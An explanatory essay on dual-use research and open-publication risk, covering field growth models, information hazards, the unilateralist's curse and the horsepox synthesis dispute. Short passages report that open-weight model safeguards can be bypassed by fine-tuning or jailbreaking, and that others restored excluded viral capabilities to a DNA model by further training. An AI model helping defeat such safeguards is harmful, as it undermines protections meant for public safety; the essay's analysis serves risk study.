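# Open-publication risk in dual-use research: how growth in a research field can increase the chance of harmful discoveries

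## What does it mean to call a growing research field a risk?

Open-publication risk is the chance that scientific results that anyone can read or use will help cause serious harm. Physicists argued about it in 1939, when some wanted to keep new findings on nuclear fission out of the journals, and the same argument continues today in research on dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is usually about a particular paper. A less familiar concern is that a field may become more likely to produce something dangerous as it gains researchers and money, even if everyone in it means well and publishes only ordinary work. This claim is harder to assess, partly because several of its words have more than one meaning.

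### The terms

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, can help health officials prepare for a pandemic or help someone start one. This is the most common sense of the term today. According to a January 2017 article in The Conversation, the term can also refer to technology with both military and civilian uses, such as the packet switching that underlies the internet, or to work that could be either defensive or offensive, such as Project Clear Vision, in which American researchers set out to recreate a Soviet bomblet for dispersing biological weapons. The military-civilian sense differs from the most common one because some military uses are good and some civilian uses are bad.

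The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) links dual-use research to the possibility of intentional misuse. It reserves a stronger label, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. This second label is needed because almost any biological research could conceivably be misused, so "dual-use" alone excludes very little.

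Open publication means releasing papers, data, code or models for anyone to read or use.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), gives the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon as an example. Less detailed information can also be hazardous. The idea of a fission bomb alone might be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and a demonstration that such a bomb works is useful to anyone thinking of building another. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, a risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even one that is already public. A growing field could create this hazard without finding anything new, because more people write and talk about its subject.

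Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. This definition includes much harmless biology, such as altering a bacterium to make human insulin. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, as the H5N1 bird flu experiments of 2011 did. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. Research that meets both conditions cannot receive federal money. Research that might meet them can receive it only after an independent body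 has reviewed the work to make sure it does not meet both. The condition about consequences is a matter of judgement, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such work.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are available for anyone to download. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an early example. Someone who downloads such a model gets a working tool rather than the description a paper would provide. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models enable research and broaden access, but that nobody can recall them after release and that users can bypass their built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or jailbreaking (using inputs that defeat a model's refusals).

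Field growth is an increase in the people, money or automated labour devoted to a line of research. Automated labour is a recent source of growth. AI systems now write code and run analyses that programmers and graduate students used to do, so a field can grow without hiring anyone, and much faster than a university can train a doctoral student. Headcounts will not capture this growth, and rules written for laboratories may not cover all of it. The U.S. government's 2026 policy applies once researchers plan to make a dangerous agent that a computer helped to design, but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. The policy also calls for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

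### One paper or a whole field

People who debate dual-use research often confuse the question of whether a given paper should be published, in full or at all, with the question of whether a whole field should grow. The dispute over publishing the H5N1 results was about the first question. A government deciding to double its spending on pathogen research is answering the second. Editors consider publication after the work is finished, when the researchers and their colleagues already know the results. Funders, universities and companies make the decisions about a field's growth years earlier, often without regarding them as decisions about safety.

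According to The Conversation, the US National Academies met on 4 January 2017 to discuss who, if anyone, should control the spread of sensitive findings in the life sciences, but reached no firm conclusion. Five days later, the outgoing Obama administration issued guidance on whether certain gain-of-function experiments should go ahead. Such an experiment had to be the only way to answer a particular scientific question, and its benefits had to exceed its risks. The guidance applies to experiments one at a time, so it does not address the risk from a whole field's growth.

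The 2026 policy comes closer, because it withdraws federal money from an entire category of work. Its rules on publication are milder. Research institutions must avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security, and when a project might fall into the banned category, the researchers' planned safeguards can include telling a journal's publisher about the work before submitting a manuscript. The policy leaves journals to decide whether to review such manuscripts more strictly. WHO notes that many editors already screen for dual-use implications, but voluntarily and unevenly.

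Whether a field should grow and whether a particular paper should be published are separate questions. Someone can want a much larger field of vaccine research and still want an editor to hold back one of its papers, or want a field to shrink and see no harm in publishing everything it produces. Careful review of single papers also cannot replace a judgment about the field, because a reviewer looks at what one manuscript adds to what is already public, and a series of trivial additions can add up to something dangerous.

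Bostrom calls harm on this larger scale a development hazard. Progress in a field of knowledge brings new capabilities, which can have bad consequences whether or not any particular rivals are competing at the time. In his main example, basic work on quantum and particle physics laid the theoretical foundations for the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though many of the physicists had entered the profession for the joy of discovery. An editor reading the physics papers as they arrived would have had little reason to stop most of them.

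A society worried about the knowledge a field might produce can invest less in discovering it, as Bostrom observes, without banning or censoring anything. Scholars are likely to think that their own field deserves support, which is a reason to include outsiders in that decision. But Bostrom also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that the benefits of information may so far outweigh its harms that societies still spend too little on it.

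### From more money to harm

The argument that growth is risky has several steps. More people and money enter a field, the field produces more results, more of those results become public, more actors become able to use them, and eventually somebody or something does harm. Each step is plausible, but none is guaranteed to happen.

More researchers usually produce more results, though not always in proportion, since newcomers may duplicate others' work. Few of the results are dangerous. When the United States paused risky pathogen experiments in the years before 2017, it initially stopped 18 studies, which The Conversation calls a vanishingly small proportion of all research. But that figure includes only the studies officials thought to stop, so it would leave out any whose danger nobody had noticed.

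How much of a field's research becomes public depends on who does it. Academic scientists build their careers on publishing, so most of their findings become public. Companies and military laboratories withhold more, and a field that grows mainly inside them may add little to the open literature. In AI, keeping a model closed has delayed public access to similar capabilities for a limited time. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

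Reading a result is far from being able to use it, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge that people learn by doing or from one another, not from papers. But advances outside the field can make the result easier to use. Bostrom points out that engineers of biological weapons would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. Machines that synthesise DNA were already becoming better and easier to obtain when he wrote. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made a similar point about AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. When a system does work that used to take human labour and expertise, attacks become cheaper and more people can carry them out. Growth in one field can therefore make results that another field published years earlier more dangerous.

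The last step is the least predictable, since most people who could do harm never do. WHO distinguishes a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which also includes how likely and how severe the harm would be. A dangerous paper is a hazard. Calling a growing field a risk is a claim about likelihood and severity, which the existence of dangerous papers does not establish on its own. Changes along the chain can also offset one another. If a field doubles its output while the dangerous share falls by half, the number of dangerous results stays the same.

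### Accident, misuse and misjudgement

Growth in a research field can lead to harm through an accident, deliberate misuse, or the work of a well-meaning builder who misjudges the danger. These outcomes depend on publication to different degrees, and different measures would prevent them.

A laboratory accident can cause harm even if nothing is published. In 2014, an incomplete procedure at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, left anthrax spores alive and exposed workers there to them. A field with more laboratories has more places where a procedure can fail, so a ban on sensitive papers would barely reduce this part of the risk.

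Restrictions on publication mostly address deliberate misuse, in which a hostile reader finds a result and applies it. But attackers can also come from inside a field. According to *Dual Use Research*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, the anthrax in the letters sent to American officials in 2001 came from strains held at the U.S. Army's own infectious disease institute. The primary suspect was a senior biodefence researcher there, whose guilt remains unproven. If the suspicion was right, withholding papers from the public would have made no difference, and growth matters because it gives more people access to dangerous material.

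Unlike an accident, harm from a well-meaning builder can occur when everything goes according to plan, because the plan itself is the mistake. There is reason to expect such cases, since WHO says that many researchers may not fully recognise the dual-use potential of their work. People can also see the danger of what they are making but misjudge the reasons for making it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. Bostrom considers that fear reasonable at the time, though it proved unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought that he had been right to join, but had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose without one. In AI, a developer might train a powerful system in the sincere belief that it will do what its designers intend.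 Such a person would pass any background check, so vetting readers does not help, and better containment helps only if somebody suspects that there is something to contain. A colleague who examines the plan closely and objects might help, as might having fewer people able to carry it out, but the first remedy favours a larger field and the second a smaller one.

### Where people disagree

Some people think growth in a research field adds danger, because each new group could produce a harmful result or help one spread. Others think growth makes a field safer, because a larger field has more people to catch errors and more talent and money for safety work. Others think growth changes little, because somebody else would soon make the same discoveries anyway. And some think the risk depends on which parts of a field grow rather than on its total size.

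These positions are more compatible than their advocates tend to admit. Growth could add danger in one discipline and protection in another, or do both in the same discipline at different times. If others would eventually make the same harmful discoveries anyway, the same is presumably true of many protective ones, and a larger field would mostly change when both kinds are made. It would still matter a great deal whether the defence came before the weapon.

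## Why would more researchers make a harmful discovery more likely?

The simplest argument treats research as a series of chances. Suppose each researcher in a field has a small probability p of making a certain kind of harmful discovery over some period, say ten years. The probability that one researcher does not make it is 1 − p. If the researchers' chances are independent, the probability that none of N researchers makes it is (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one does is

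P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each researcher independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p = 0.001) of making the discovery, a field of 100 people has about a 9.5% chance of producing it. A field of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a field of 2,000 has an 86% chance. This is true even if no one is careless or means harm.

Growing a field from 100 researchers to 200 nearly doubles the risk, from 9.5% to 18%, because P is close to N times p when that product is small. Growing it from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the risk by only about a third. The second expansion adds more percentage points (23 against 9), but it takes ten times as many new researchers, so each one adds about 0.02 points instead of 0.09.

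The curve flattens because a large field will probably make the discovery anyway, so the risk is high where the curve is flat. The chance of at least one release is the right measure for a secret, because a secret can only get out once. Laboratory accidents each do separate damage, so the right measure for them is the expected number, N times p, which doubles whenever the field doubles, even if it is already large.

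### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that researchers' chances are independent, but researchers read the same journals, train in the same laboratories and meet the same obstacles. Most importantly, if the discovery is impossible, none of them will make it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is impossible, and that each researcher has a 0.002 chance of making it if it is possible. The average chance per person is still 0.001, but a field of 1,000 now has a 43% chance of making the discovery instead of 63%, and that chance cannot exceed 50% however large the field grows. Shared progress has the opposite effect, because one group's paper can raise the chances of everyone who reads it.

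Researchers also differ in p. In a field of 1,000, ten specialists might each have a one in ten chance of making the discovery, and everyone else no chance. The average is again 0.001, and the risk is similar, at 65%. Adding ten more specialists raises the risk to 88%, but adding another thousand people who cannot make the discovery leaves it at 65%. The size of a field is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless we know whether the newcomers could make the discovery.

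The formula also keeps p fixed as the field grows, but in practice p can change as researchers learn. After a near miss, they may give up certain experiments or get better at recognising danger, which would lower p. If p halves while the field doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers, the risk stays at 63%. But researchers also learn how to do difficult things, so p can rise even when the field isn't growing.

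If nothing else changes, adding a person who might make the discovery always raises the chance that someone makes it. Most disagreement about growth is over whether anything else changes.

### Crowding

As a field grows, each added researcher probably contributes less, an effect called crowding. Newcomers repeat one another's experiments, compete for the same equipment and find that their predecessors have already solved the easier problems. A simple model has the number of discoveries grow as N^k, where N is the number of researchers and k is between 0 and 1. If k is 1, there is no crowding, and the closer k is to 0, the less newcomers add.

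With k = 0.3, 10% more researchers make 1.1^0.3 = 1.029 times as many discoveries, or about 3% more. Doubling the number of researchers adds 23%, and doubling the number of discoveries would take about ten times as many researchers. The value 0.3 is only an illustration. With k = 0.7, the same 10% growth would yield 7% more discoveries, so drawing conclusions about a real field requires estimating its k.

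If crowding slows harmful discoveries as much as it slows others, growth is much less risky. When a field of 1,000 researchers doubled, its chance of making the harmful discovery would rise from 63% to about 71%, rather than to 86%. But crowding may affect harmful discoveries differently, because researchers who find the popular questions taken have a reason to move to neglected ones, where fewer people have thought about what could go wrong.

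### Bostrom's urn

This argument assumes there is something harmful to find. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If such a technology is possible, researchers will eventually discover it if they keep looking, and nobody will be able to un-invent it.

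Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A physicist who realised this could not explain the danger to colleagues without spreading the idea. If a government banned nuclear physics, people would wonder why, and some of them would work it out. Somebody who opposed the ban might publish the secret, and scientists in other countries would discover it independently.

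Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the state of the world when it is discovered. Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

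Growth has a different effect in the urn model than in the formula. If research continues until the urn is empty, someone will draw the black ball regardless of the field's size. A larger field only means that this happens sooner, which leaves less time to develop a defence or improve policing. Bostrom says that a vulnerability can close once protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent.

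The urn metaphor also makes research look more random than it is, because researchers choose their questions and funders choose which researchers to support. If they can tell roughly which lines of research are dangerous, a field can grow in other directions. No one has drawn a black ball so far, which is some evidence that such balls are rare. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a civilisation that had drawn one would not have survived to consider the question.

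### The unilateralist's curse

Harm can also depend on what people decide to do with what they already know. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the result could help people develop defences, but also help someone make a weapon. Most of them think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

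The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to become more likely as the number of well-meaning people who could each do it alone grows. In the model by Bostrom and his co-authors, the act has a true value that nobody knows, which is positive if the act does more good than harm. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is above zero. Everyone wants what is best for the world, and the errors average out to zero, so nobody is biased towards acting.

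Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly judge the act to be good when their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. That 16% takes the place of p in the earlier formula. With five people, the chance that somebody acts is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The same calculation for worse acts gives the following chances that at least one person goes ahead:

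| People able to act | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90% | 13% |

The chance that someone will try a very bad idea rises as the group grows, although it takes a larger group to make this likely than it would for a less bad idea. According to a footnote in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), that chance approaches certainty unless there is a limit to how badly anyone can misjudge an idea, and the idea is so bad that even the largest possible misjudgment wouldn't make it seem worth trying.

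This result is compatible with the familiar idea that large groups have better judgement than small ones. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. When anyone can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides what happens, so a growing field can become more likely to do something foolish even as its average judgement improves.

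Crowding in a field doesn't protect against the release of a harmful result, because the thousandth researcher to join may discover almost nothing new and still be able to post a colleague's result online. The risk would be lower if researchers made similar errors of judgment, since a group who all think alike is less likely to contain one extreme optimist. But if they share a mistake that makes publishing the result look good, they may all be willing to do it.

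The unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can reverse the act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one person can block a project. If every member of a large committee has a veto, at least one is likely to underestimate a good project and block it. Giving more people the power to stop research would therefore replace the error of allowing harmful work with the error of blocking good work.

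### Would sensible people hold back?

People who understand the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. A similar problem arises in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value, so a rational bidder bids less to compensate. A researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous result can reason the same way. Her choice only matters if everyone else who could publish has decided not to. If they have, they probably judged the result more harmful than she did, which is a reason to doubt her own estimate.

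Bostrom and colleagues work out how much more cautious people should be in a simple case, where the true values of possible acts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each person should act only if their estimate of an act's value is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above about 1 in a group of four. In the earlier example of an act with a true value of −1, the threshold for four people cuts the chance that at least one of them acts from about 50% to about 9%.

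Caution of this kind can reduce the risk and also stop it from growing with the field. The 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues describes people who each see a green light if an act seems good or a red light if it seems bad, where a green light is right only 75% of the time. Suppose that red lights are equally reliable, that good and bad acts are equally common, and that the stakes are the same either way. If 15 people all act whenever they see green, a bad act goes ahead 99% of the time. The best rule they can all follow without communicating is to act on a green light only about 15% of the time. A bad act then goes ahead about 43% of the time, and this figure hardly changes under the best rule for a larger group. However, the 15 people also miss a good act about 18% of the time.

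This is a serious objection to treating the curse as a law about large groups. The curse applies to people who act on their first impressions, not to everyone who can act alone. But the correction requires people to know roughly how many others are in the same position and how reliable their judgements are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make this calculation, especially when an act's value is hard to express as a single number. They also point out that science rewards originality and being first. A researcher who privately decides to hold back may lose the credit to someone who does not, which makes restraint less likely even among people who understand the argument.

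### Is acting alone usually a good thing?

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives examples of people who were right to ignore their peers, including Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov. It argues that most people already face strong pressure to conform, including lost funding and punishment, so another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. Where caution is necessary, as in weapons technology, the essay maintains that the dangers are already well understood and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

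Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people would be less willing to act alone in these situations, but they admit that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed it. They explain that other forces may have held people back too much, so that the curse brought independent action closer to the right level. They also suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

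Both explanations are plausible but hard to test. Many of the famous examples also fit the model badly, because the unilateralist's curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Tubman, for example, did not share a goal with the slaveholders she defied. The model better fits a researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, because the colleagues who object usually also want to prevent disease.

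Acting alone is easiest to justify when mistakes are small or reversible. It is acceptable for ninety-nine eccentric theories to be wrong if the hundredth transforms medicine. The same odds would be unacceptable if one failure could start a pandemic. One reader of the essay suggested the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", under which researchers could disagree freely but would consult others before doing anything irreversible. The rule is harder to follow when sharing the idea is itself the dangerous act.

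### Do institutions already deal with the problem?

Researchers are rarely completely free to act on their own estimates. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument in theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem in practice. A single country or even a city might be able to afford a project to cool the planet, but he thinks a city would be very unlikely to start one over the objections of the rest of the world. Long international negotiations would come first, in which the parties would have to share information and compare their estimates.

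Sometimes a system works better if individuals do not hold back. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. She should almost certainly pass it to the next stage of development, because her optimism does little harm when later stages exist to find such problems.

Armstrong makes exceptions for unlikely but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Societies build safeguards in response to past problems, so these may not suit a disaster that has never happened. His example is gain-of-function research on flu viruses. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods may work well for ordinary science, but they weren't designed for experiments that could cause a pandemic.

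### The horsepox paper

A 2018 dispute about a virus shows how the curse might work in practice. In a paper published in PLOS ONE on 19 January, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues reported building the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect humans, but it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the variola virus, and almost nobody is immune to it.

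Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 goes ahead with research that everyone ought to leave alone. The publication process resembled the curse, since two journals rejected the paper before PLOS ONE accepted it, according to ScienceAlert. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, reports that scientists and public health experts had written to the publisher to advise against publication. He does not think journals can be relied on to stop dangerous papers, since "it only requires one willing publication". If each journal had a one in three chance of accepting a paper, an author who tried three would succeed about 70% of the time. But journals reject papers for many reasons, so the two rejections may have had nothing to do with danger.

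Inglesby's main objection is that the work made it easier to create smallpox without enough benefit. The researchers hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but Inglesby saw no sign that anyone would pay for the years of work this would take. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also had a stored sample of horsepox that it would have been willing to share. Evans told NPR that his inquiries had convinced him the stored virus "wasn't suitable for our goals" (Michigan Public, 2018).

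The biochemist Kevin Esvelt was more concerned about the publicity. He argued in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that specialists already knew researchers could assemble large viruses, because researchers had assembled much larger genomes. He argued that most other people would not have made the connection until news articles about horsepox explained it. If he is right, much of the danger was an attention hazard, and the journalists and critics who discussed the horsepox paper added to it.

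Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, replied to these criticisms. They agreed that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for variola. But they argued that talented scientists did not need their paper, because earlier publications already contained the knowledge. They also argued that the work still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They expected synthetic biology to help with vaccines and cancer treatments, and thought governments should control dangerous products, such as variola itself, rather than try to hold back the technology. They said they had obtained every institutional approval they needed, had told WHO about their research interests and had asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

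Their point about existing knowledge has independent support. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, said the experiment demonstrated abilities that scientists already assumed they had. Evans said much the same in an interview with the health news outlet STAT, which appears in Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, and added that researchers had been telling WHO so for years. But Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on WHO's own smallpox research committee, who said that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. The authors' defence also has some tension in it, because the more their methods help other scientists develop vaccines from related viruses, the harder it is to believe that those methods would not help someone trying to make smallpox.

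The approvals are a good test of Armstrong's view, because several institutions looked at the work and none stopped it. Inglesby argues that the greatest danger came from the information in the paper, whereas conventional biosafety reviews mainly aim to protect laboratory workers and the surrounding community. WHO's smallpox research committee, which might have taken a broader view, did not hear about the experiment until it was finished, even though Evans was a member. This is compatible with the authors' statement that they had told WHO about their interests, since they could have described a general interest without mentioning a specific plan. Horsepox therefore looks like one of Armstrong's exceptions, because it involved a new technology, a small chance of an enormous disaster, and reviewers whose usual questions did not cover that risk.

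It is less clear whether this was a case of the curse. It was one only if the paper did more harm than good, which its authors deny, and if other capable researchers had considered the same work and decided against it. Nobody knows how many did. In the model, people also act only for the common good, but a biotech company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, funded the research, and Noyce and Evans mention "commercial freedom to operate" as one advantage of making the virus themselves. Business interest could explain the decision without any error of judgement.

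The number of people who could make a similar decision is probably rising. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis had fallen about 250-fold in ten years, which can let more laboratories do such work even if the field hires nobody. Attitudes may also change after somebody goes first. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Perhaps the earlier alarm had been excessive, or perhaps people had simply got used to the idea. If they had got used to it, later researchers' judgements are not independent of the first one's, because each decision to go ahead makes the next one easier.

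## How can ordinary papers add up to a dangerous capability?

The scientists who synthesized the horsepox virus knew their method could also be used for smallpox, and they published it. Most researchers never face that choice because nothing in their papers looks dangerous, but their work can still help somebody cause harm. Harmless results may be dangerous when combined, a paper may show that something people only suspected is possible, or a warning may catch a malicious reader's attention.

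Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by what the reader learns. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a capable person can develop without detailed instructions. An attention hazard can arise from drawing attention to an idea or details, even when they are already public.

One paper can pose all of these risks, and removing one may leave the others. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) describes a group that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence. The journal agreed because nobody had developed an antitoxin. Withholding the sequence reduced the data hazard, but readers still learned that such a toxin might exist and that the usual antitoxins did not seem to work against it.

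### Harmless results that combine

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Many such projects require several pieces of information, and publishing one piece does less harm when more of the others are still unknown. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, because publishing it saves a bad actor the most work. That piece could be a new technique with many uses, published by people who have never worked with a pathogen.

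The mathematics here differs from that of a single discovery. Suppose a capability requires five results, each harmless alone, and each researcher has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing any particular one of them over ten years. The chance that a field publishes all five is the chance for one result, multiplied by itself five times:

| Researchers | Chance of publishing one particular result | Chance of publishing all five |
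|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | less than 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 48% |

When the field doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers, the chance of discovering a given piece rises by about a third, but the chance of discovering all the pieces becomes nearly five times as large. A small field is therefore safer than the simple formula suggests, and the risk can rise steeply once most of the pieces are public.

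The example is simplified. Researchers follow one another's work, so related results tend to appear together, and a field is more likely to publish either all of the pieces or few of them. Somebody must also notice that the pieces fit together. That may be the hardest step in a large literature, but AI systems that can search and summarise thousands of papers could make it easier.

Some combinations involve software. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses. The model then showed a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This ability could help vaccine designers,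 and it falls far short of designing a pathogen. But it is the kind of ability the developers had tried to keep out of the model, and other people produced it by adding data.

The number of such tools is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts closely examined 57 of the most advanced tools, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

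Advances in other fields, such as DNA synthesis, can make an old paper more hazardous. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise people to consider where technology is heading as well as what a result would allow today. That is hard for an editor, who would have to predict progress in fields other than the paper's own.

### Proof that something is possible

In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published a study of a modified mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people worried that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the vaccine. The researchers had not set out to show that a virus could be changed to defeat a vaccine. They showed it only for mousepox in mice, so whether a similar change would work in humans remained untested.

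A demonstration that an approach works is useful even to someone who cannot copy it. A group that doesn't know whether the approach can work risks wasting years on it. If the group thinks there is a one in ten chance that it can work, learning that it does makes an attempt look about ten times as likely to succeed, even without any practical details.

Lewis and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the mousepox paper should have been published. The Australian government largely favoured publication because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what the change could do. Critics thought information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger society. Another team at the same institution argued that nobody should have attempted the experiment because its result was predictable. If they were right, the paper mainly confirmed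 a prediction. Some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

There were also stories of other researchers who had got surprising and possibly dangerous results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. Nobody can count such cases, but if the stories are true, ordinary research produces unwelcome surprises more often than the published literature shows.

A 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues is a similar example from chemistry. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers took an AI model built for drug discovery and, within hours, used it to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known agents and others new. The same knowledge of what makes a molecule harmful served both to find medicines and to find toxic molecules.

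But the model produced only a list of molecules. The known agents on it are some evidence that the model's predictions were sensible, but they don't establish that the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, that anyone could make them, or that they would be stable enough to use as weapons. A government or terrorist group looking for a poison already has well-tested ones to choose from, so a long list of untested candidates might not help it much. The study's clearest result was an idea hazard, because it showed how quickly a tool for making drugs could be turned to finding poisons.

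### Warnings that attract attention

Someone who wants to cause harm has many ways to do it and must search for a good one. Bostrom points out that defenders can do part of this search for the attacker. If experts talk mostly about viral attacks, they signal that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. The better experts are at identifying society's greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

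Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan learned that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, which inspired it to develop its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. For the al-Qaeda example, they cite a 2002 New Yorker article by Lawrence Wright.

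These examples concern motives, which are hard for outsiders to establish, and both Japan and al-Qaeda may have had other reasons. Neither example suggests that the warnings provided technical help. But if the account of al-Qaeda is correct, officials trying to prevent bioterrorism made it more likely without revealing any secrets.

Silence can also backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that loud criticism of a published paper advertises its contents and may reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

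In a large field, each author may reasonably think that one more article about a known danger makes little difference, even if the articles together make the danger famous. Bostrom says one would like to believe that studying such risks reduces them on balance, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

### Why papers may not be enough

The danger also depends on what readers can do with what they read. A complete set of instructions for a nuclear weapon would be useful only to something like a state, as Lewis and colleagues observe, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Publishing an easy discovery adds little if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but it may add more if they are many and unskilled, because they may be unable to make even an easy discovery themselves.

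Unskilled readers also lack the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on, and papers do not convey it. This is the strongest objection to the argument. Lewis and colleagues cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) for the view that scientists seldom write this know-how down, and that the lack of it may be an important barrier to misuse.

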